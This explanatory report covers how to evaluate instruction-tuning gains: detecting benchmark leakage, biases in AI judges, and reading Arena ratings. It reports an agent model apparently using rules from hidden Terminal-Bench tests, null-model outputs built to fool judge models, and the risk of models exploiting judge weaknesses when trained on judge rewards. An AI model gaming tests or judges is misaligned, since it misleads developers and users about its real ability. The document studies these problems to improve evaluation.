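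Testers can also use similarity to estimate how much a leak matters. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Ganhotra reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that they found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the problems most similar to the pre-training data and performance on the least similar ones. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code are probably easier anyway.

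### Testing the model instead

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour. One approach measures how predictable the model finds the test text. Shi and colleagues (2024) look only at the least predictable tokens. In its simplest form, the score is

(1/k) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the k tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. New text usually contains a few surprising words, while memorised text contains hardly any, so a high score suggests that the model has seen the text. Formulaic text also scores high, though, and this limits what the method can prove.

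A related method is to sample many answers to a question and treat near-identical ones as a sign of memorisation. This can give false positives with tuned models, because tuning often makes a model's answers more uniform even when no test questions have leaked.

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first half of an item and checks whether it supplies the second half word for word. A presentation by Zheng, Lin and colleagues quotes an extreme case from OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of a task and the reference fix when given only the task's ID. The evidence is weaker with a longer prompt, because the model may be able to guess the rest of a question from its first half. A model can also have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

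The remaining methods change the test. GSM1k (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, is a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much worse on GSM1k was probably trained on the GSM8K questions or too narrowly on similar ones. A drop of less than about 3 points could be due to chance, since that is the 95% margin on the difference when each set has about 1,300 questions and accuracy is near 80%.

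A perturbed variant changes a benchmark's questions so that memorised answers no longer work. GSM-Plus does this to GSM8K. Variants take less work to write than new questions, but a drop in score is harder to interpret because the changed questions may simply be more difficult. A useful comparison is the drop for a model that is unlikely to have seen the originals.

### Letting base models run on

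Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, adapted the completion test so that the prompt contains no part of the item to be recited. They gave a base model three to eight solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer until it reached a length limit. Base models normally make up new questions when they continue like this. If the questions match other items in the test set, the model has almost certainly seen those items before.

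A generated item counted as leaked only if the full question, any options or passage, and the reference answer all matched the benchmark, ignoring capitalization and spacing. For code, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that passed the tests did not count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the clearest examples. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". After a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the test set completely, again in order. The order suggests that the training data contained the test file itself, not just scattered quotations from it. It doesn't show that anyone put the file there on purpose, since such files are easy to collect by accident.

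Qin and colleagues ran the probe on four base models and 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items that leaked for seven of the benchmarks and the average score over all 20, in percent.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
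| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The matches in the WinoGrande row come from the benchmark's design, not from leakage. WinoGrande pairs sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. Qin and colleagues warn against reading these matches as leakage, yet they still count the items as wrong in their adjusted averages. That choice accounts for over a third of the small drops for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview.

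The HumanEval+ row has the opposite problem, because the strict rule treats most of its questions as clean even though ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of them. ERNIE wrote out only 6.1% with the matching solution. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. If a match on the question alone counts, ERNIE's adjusted average falls further, to 60.93.

A result of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean, since the probe only detects text that the model reproduces. The tests found extensive leakage in one recent base model and, for HumanEval, in a second. Despite the paper's title, testing four models at a single point in time can't show that leakage is accelerating. Anyone who tunes a public base model may inherit such a leak.

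### What the adjusted score means

On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% when leaked items count as wrong. That looks like a model that can hardly do arithmetic, but most of the fall comes from the scoring rule. Let m be the share of items that leaked, S the ordinary score and S′ the adjusted score. Then

accuracy on unmatched items = S′ / (1 − m)

accuracy on leaked items = (S − S′) / m

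For GSM8K, the first formula gives 17.2 / 0.199, or about 86%. The same calculation for ERNIE on four benchmarks gives these results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Leaked | Ordinary score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on unmatched items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 |
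| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 |

ERNIE solved all six of the unmatched HumanEval problems, but its adjusted score is only 3.7% because the score is calculated as if the model would have failed every leaked problem without having seen it. The adjusted score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability rather than an estimate of it, and only if the unmatched problems did not leak too.

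The accuracy on unmatched items is a better estimate, but it may be too high, because if a model reproduces 80% of a test, its training data probably included some of the other 20% as well.

The results for GPQA-Main are the most worrying. ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the leaked items than on the unmatched ones, give or take about 9 points. Its score on the unmatched items was 50%, close to the other three models' scores on the whole test (47.5% to 50.9%). Most of ERNIE's lead on this benchmark therefore probably comes from memorization, unless the leaked questions are also easier. The other models' accuracy on the same questions would show whether they are. Memorization seems to have helped less on GSM8K, perhaps because ERNIE could already solve most of the problems without it.

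Qin and colleagues point out that ERNIE drops from first place to last after the adjustment. This reversal depends on giving no credit for leaked items. If the average uses only unmatched items, ERNIE scores about 84% and remains first, while the others stay at about 78% to 80%. The first calculation is too harsh and the second is probably too generous. Determining which ranking is right would require questions that none of the four models has seen.

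### Signs of leakage in tuned models

The continuation probe suits base models because tuned models have learned to stop after answering. For tuned models, Qin and colleagues repeated two studies from October and November 2026.

The first was MaxxBench, in which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the tests to match. One change was to require lowercase filenames. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

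These drops are weak evidence of leakage. The original tasks come from DeepSWE. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. Both models kept just over 80% of their original score, which we would also expect if the changes simply made the tasks harder. Qin and colleagues treat the result as a sign of narrow optimisation for the benchmark, not of leaked items.

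In the second, more troubling study, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent command-line tasks and grades the results with tests the agent can't see. According to Qin and colleagues, in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules that existed only in those hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

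Qin and colleagues repeated this in two ways on Terminal-Bench 4.0. First, they let each model work normally and had a judge model look for hidden rules in what the tested model wrote. The judge ignored any rule that had appeared in earlier tool output. This is a sensible precaution because agents sometimes find solutions online during a test, as Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* warns. Second, they prefilled the start of each model's reasoning so that the model would list the instructions it had received.

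| Tasks on which the judge found a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a difference as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The results for Kimi K3 roughly show how often a model guesses a rule or the judge makes a mistake. The rate is higher when the model has to list its instructions, which encourages it to make up plausible ones.

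Some of the examples are more convincing than others. When asked to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task doesn't mention them. Such ranges are standard in textbooks, so the model may have been drawing on general musical knowledge. General knowledge is a poor explanation for what it did in another task, about measuring beta radiation. The model considered an extra correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to apply it, but decided against it because, it said, its instructions forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

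It is unclear how the model learned these rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the extra training included substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of types of task. The test files may have been in the new training data. Or the model may have practised on these tasks and learned the rules by trial and error, because a reward based on hidden tests reveals what the tests require even if the model never sees them. K3 may also have already learned the rules in pre-training, with the extra training making K3.1 Pro more likely to use them.

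### Leaks that return after tuning

Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether tuning can bring back the effect of a leak in pre-training. They used four small base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3. They continued pre-training each model on 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. They then tuned both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items. One set of runs used SFT, and another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards computed by a program.

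Right after the leak, the contaminated model scored much higher than the clean one. By the end of pre-training, the gap had shrunk to almost nothing, so a tester who compared the two base models then would have found no problem. The gap came back after tuning. On GSM8K, it was above 2 points in seven of eight comparisons and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

These gaps are small compared with the noise. For two models that score around 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points on GSM8K and about 6 on MBPP, before counting random variation between training runs. Few of the gaps would be convincing alone, but nearly all of them are in the same direction, which is the evidence.

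SFT usually gave contaminated models a larger advantage on the leaked benchmark than reinforcement learning with GRPO did, but no advantage on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so the extra points came from memory. With GRPO, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. They suspect that having seen good examples in the test's exact format helped.

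The mathematics half of this finding is doubtful, because GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions. A model that has memorized the originals may do better on the edited versions without improving at mathematics. HumanEval is not made from MBPP questions, so the coding result is better evidence of a general improvement.

As the models got larger, the advantage from the leak became more specific to the leaked benchmark after SFT and less specific after GRPO. This pattern comes from only four models in two families, so it is suggestive at most and may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

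The experiment shows why a gain from tuning can mislead even when the tuning data is clean. Take two copies of a model, one with a leak in its pre-training data and one without. Then

gain with leak − gain without leak = gap after tuning − gap before tuning

Suppose two base models both score 40% on a benchmark, but one was exposed to the test questions before instruction tuning. After identical tuning, the clean model scores 55% and the contaminated one 59%. The true effect of tuning is 15 points, but a developer who has only the contaminated model will measure 19. Searching the tuning data would not reveal the leak, because it happened before tuning.

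A leak can also hide a gain. ERNIE's base model already scores 100% on HumanEval, so no amount of tuning could raise that score.

In practice, nobody has an otherwise identical model trained without the leaked questions. A tester can instead split the benchmark into leaked and unmatched items and calculate the gain on each. Suppose tuning adds 24 points on the leaked items and 16 on the others. Tuning may have produced the extra 8 points by helping the model recall memorized answers. But with 200 leaked items and 800 others, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points if the tester treats all the scores as independent, so the gap could be due to chance. The tester should still report the gain on the unmatched items, since leakage is less likely to have affected it.

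### What to ask a developer for

Developers sometimes disclose suspected memorisation. Ganhotra cites the 2026 launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, where notes beside the coding scores mention signs of memorisation in the benchmarks. Such notes give readers reason to doubt a score, but no estimate of how wrong it might be. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues also ask for routine reports on decontamination, the removal of test items from training data.

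For a claimed gain from instruction tuning, the useful things to ask for are:

- The stages that the developer searched. These should include pre-training, synthetic data, tuning examples and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. If the base model came from another company, ask what that company searched.
- The matching rule, and whether it can find paraphrases and translations.
- The share of each benchmark's questions that had a match, as well as the number of training samples removed. Twenty thousand removed samples could be copies of ten questions or of ten thousand.
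- The base and tuned models' scores on matched and unmatched items separately, with the number of items in each group.
- A continuation probe on the base model, with the length limit and some of the raw output.
- Both models' scores on new or altered questions, alongside those of another model that is unlikely to have seen the originals.
- For agents, full transcripts and a list of everything the hidden tests require that the task doesn't mention. An agent that keeps meeting requirements nobody told it about has probably seen the tests or trained against them.
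- The result for every item, so that outsiders can repeat the calculations with a different matching rule.

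## Checking whether an AI judge rewards style

Benchmarks scored by an AI judge have no answer key to leak, but the judge may give longer, tidier or more confident answers higher scores even when they are no better. Instruction tuning changes these same features, so scores can rise even when the content has not improved.

### How a judge benchmark works

The two best-known pipelines are AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe and correct, and Arena-Hard-Auto, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced. Both report a win rate, but they arrive at it differently:

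| Step | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 805, typical of what people asked a public demo | 500 difficult ones, filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | An early GPT-4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo by default |
| Instructions | Pick the output that people would prefer | Solve the task first, then rate the pair on a five-point scale |
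| Order of the answers | Random | Both orders, so 1,000 verdicts |
| Score | Average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer | Win rate estimated from all the verdicts, with a confidence interval |

Swapping the order of the answers matters because many judges favour an answer based on its position. It doesn't control for length, layout or tone, which are the same in either order.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

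In early 2023, several teams tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the tuned models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim. The team tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

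Tests with answer keys gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, tuning lowered the 7B model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and coding (HumanEval) did not improve either. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's manner:

| Measure | Base model | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
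|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

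Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from format, since the test requires an exact match and the tuned models had learned to chat. The raters were responding partly to real improvements, because the imitation models stayed on task far better than their base models and produced less toxic text, and users value both. But the ratings did not show that the models had caught up with ChatGPT. Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 gave the same trends.

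### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, and it had a large effect on win rates in the original AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It first fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

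P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γₓ )

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, d is the length difference between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request x. After fitting the weights, the method sets d to zero for every request and averages the predicted probabilities.

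In an invented case with θ = −0.2, φ = 0.8 and no difficulty term, suppose the tuned model's answer to a request is one standard deviation longer. Its log-odds of winning are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, or a 60% chance. Setting the length term to zero reduces the log-odds to −0.2, or a 45% chance, so the tuned model goes from being more likely to win to being more likely to lose.

The correction reordered the real leaderboard too:

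| Model | Average length | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the opponent) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Snorkel's DPO-tuned Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The stronger evidence is that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the instructions about length changed.

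The correction doesn't remove the problem entirely. The June 2023 GPT-4's corrected win rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing its target length. The regression also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a model's longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, the correction takes away some credit the model deserves.

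Li and colleagues extended the correction to headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with the style correction, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more formatting lowered the corrected score further, from 41.7 to 34.9. Either that instruction made the answers worse or the method overcorrects, so a developer should publish the raw and corrected scores together.

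### Constant answers with high win rates

Could a model score well without answering anything? Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", which return the same irrelevant text whatever the request. With text designed to exploit the judge, the results were:

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
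| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Human raters would have given the null model's outputs no credit. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it further because the outputs were short.

Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, so a high score required a deliberate attack. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the attack text may not work on newer judges.

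The result means that a high win rate on a leaderboard doesn't by itself show that a model responded to the requests at all. Reading a few dozen outputs would expose a null model, which is a good reason to distrust a win rate published without them. Honest developers face a milder version of this risk if they use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, because the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge without anyone intending it.

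### Whether current judges still have these faults

The old faults have mostly changed rather than disappeared. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same tests to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed one feature of a pair of answers, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

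Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts, but at most 6% for the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalized it. The 2026 judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones to an emotional tone or an added citation. In tests that rewrote an answer's length or tone, their accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Not all of that drop is bias. Both answers in those tests were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer. Padding that answer or rewriting it in an angry tone may well make it less clear, in which case a changed verdict could be right. The citations were also invented, so penalizing them may be correct.

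Other recent studies disagree about whether judges favor longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, one of them a Llama model, clearly preferred expanded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The studies' different methods may explain the disagreement. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, in which length and quality vary together, and warn that they tried only one set of judge instructions. *Judging the Judges* tested answers expanded with filler, which isolates the effect of length better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports widespread biases in strong judges, though the strongest it names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025.

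The direction of the bias now depends on the judge, so a tester can't assume that a win rate overstates the gain from tuning. If the judge penalizes padding, the win rate may understate the gain. Cheaper judges can also reintroduce old faults. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text and cost about 37 times less than the 2026 judges. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers.

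Splitting a verdict into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria doesn't guarantee better grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. It graded both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the other 44.5%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%, 25% and 50%.

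### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may prefer answers written by itself or by related models, a bias called self-preference. This matters for instruction tuning because developers often train on another model's output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that judges can also favour models trained on data the judge generated. If GPT-4 wrote the training examples and then judges the result, it may favour the tuned model over its base model for this reason.

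Pombal and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour their own answers, using tasks where a program could check the judges' verdicts. They counted how often a judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers as with those of unrelated models. The ratio sounds worse than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On IFEval's simple constraints, most judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two of the twelve judges.

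On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored its own answers nearly 5 points out of 100 too high, and the small Gemma 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The exact sizes are uncertain because the judges were compared with a majority vote of five models, not with doctors. An error of 5 points would still be larger than many published gains.

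A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained with this control.

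The remaining self-preference was uneven. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured itself by 23 points on MMLU (though with only 58 questions), and larger models tended to keep more of the effect. Similarly, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong judges mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are better, but that when they are wrong they side with themselves more often than weak judges do. Much of the early evidence for self-preference was therefore measurement error, but the remaining effect is still a good reason not to use a judge related to either model.

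### The case for judges

AI judges remain popular because the alternatives are slow or narrow. Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating a model on Arena-Hard at $20, while Chatbot Arena needs more than 10,000 votes per model and often takes weeks. Prices have since fallen, and in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 1,000 verdicts from a 2026 judge cost between $0.31 and $7.28. Benchmarks with answer keys can't cover requests for a condolence letter or a small-business plan, which are just the sort of request instruction tuning is for.

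Judges also agree with people fairly well. Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and 0.99 when Li and colleagues adjusted both for style. But these models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that differ so much are easier to rank than two versions of one model, particularly if the tuning changed mostly style.

Agreement on individual pairs is harder to interpret. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that judges matched human experts 79% to 85% of the time. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

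κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers attribute the gap to chance. That can't be the whole explanation. With their chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may reflect disagreement about ties. Anyone quoting either number should say what happened to the ties.

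The best judges did much better on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching a kappa of 0.88. But Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, came second from last on JudgeBench with 0.28. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting mistakes.

### Validating a judge on your own data

Because judges differ so much, testers should check their chosen judge on the models and requests they are evaluating. The steps below take a few hundred answers and a few days of human work.

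1. **Label some pairs by hand.** Take 100 to 200 requests from real use and have at least three people compare the base and tuned answers without knowing which is which. Include people who can check the facts. The judge should agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a statistical test for this. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version in which different people can label different items, and about 100 items are often enough.
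2. **Plant factual errors.** Copy some good answers and change a number or name that matters, leaving the length and layout alone. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this with simple scripts. Then pair a polished answer containing an error with a plain, correct one. This puts style and accuracy in direct conflict, which the planted errors in SOS-Bench did not. Judges may do badly here, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) found them less reliable than more explicit fact-checking methods at detecting a growing number of errors.
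3. **Match the lengths.** Recalculate the win rate using only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. These may not be typical requests, so also write longer and shorter versions of the same content, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does. Pad the better answer in half the pairs and the worse one in the other half. A test that pads only the worse answers makes a judge that dislikes length look accurate.
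4. **Add a second judge from another developer.** Choose one whose developer made neither model and whose output is not in the tuning data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a comparison between judges also has to control for the quality of the answers, because a judge's relatives may really be better. Averaging judges helps but doesn't remove self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues found. Nor does agreement between judges prove them right, since the judges Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.
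5. **Report agreement by category.** List facts, mathematics, coding, advice and creative writing separately, with the number of pairs in each. With 50 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 11 points, so small differences between categories mean little.

The check should run every pair in both orders and repeat some of them unchanged. Repetition alone won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated a prompt, yet its preference for one position was 19 points from an even split. Another useful control is to include the same irrelevant answer for every prompt, which should lose nearly every comparison.

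The hand labels can also correct the judge's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers the case in which a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the true share of right answers is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

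When comparing two models, the tester should estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each. Suppose the base and tuned models are both right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of right answers from either. Suppose it also passes 20% of the base model's wrong answers but 40% of the tuned model's, because the tuned model's wrong answers sound more convincing.

| | Base | Tuned | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
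| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| Corrected with one pooled error rate | 53% | 67% | 13 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the false gain larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same error rates for different models by default, and recommends reporting the rates with confidence intervals. The hand-labelled set must also contain enough wrong answers from each model. If the tuned model is wrong 40% of the time, 100 labelled answers include only about 40 wrong ones, so a false-pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

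## Reading a public leaderboard based on human votes

A public leaderboard replaces the judge model with thousands of people who submit their own requests. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Companies mostly enter finished assistants, so the gain a reader can calculate is usually between two tuned models, such as an old version and a new one.

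### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Because a plain win rate depends on the opponents, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and predicts

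P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

The fit picks the strengths that best predict all the votes at once, so it can compare two models through shared opponents even if they have never met. Arena then converts each strength into a rating:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β ≈ 1000 + 173.7 × β

On this scale, a model that leads by d points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), leaving ties aside.

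| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

With a 50-point lead, voters still prefer the other model's answer three times in seven.

Ratings are relative, so they don't show whether voters found either answer acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat during 2024, which is reassuring for anyone using the ratings to compare models.

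A rising rating may not mean that voters are more satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. The researchers think voters' standards rose as the models improved.

### From ratings to ranks

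*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error of a rating after n votes at about 347 / √n points for evenly matched models. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points for one model's rating and about 18 points for the difference between two such models. Two models whose true ratings differ by 5 points would each need roughly 37,000 votes to be told apart.

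Arena takes this uncertainty into account when it assigns ranks. In the method of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Take three invented models:

| Model | Rating | Rank with a margin of ±12 | Rank with a margin of ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1450 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1440 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1420 | 2 | 3 |

Model B loses its tie for first place when more votes narrow the confidence intervals, even though its rating hasn't changed. The ranking rule is designed to avoid placing any model too low, so a developer can truthfully announce a "number one" model that has a lower rating than a rival.

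Changes in method can also affect a model's rank. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site began in July 2025 to give less weight to match-ups that occur often. The intervals widened and more models tied. Later that year, the site started removing votes from users with anomalous voting patterns. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues in which dropping a handful of votes changed the top model.

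### Style control

Human voters respond to layout and length, as judge models do. Arena's correction works like the length correction for AlpacaEval, by adding terms to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + Σ φ_k · z_k

z_k is the standardised difference between the two answers on style feature k, such as length or the number of headings, and φ_k is the fitted weight for that feature. The strengths β then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

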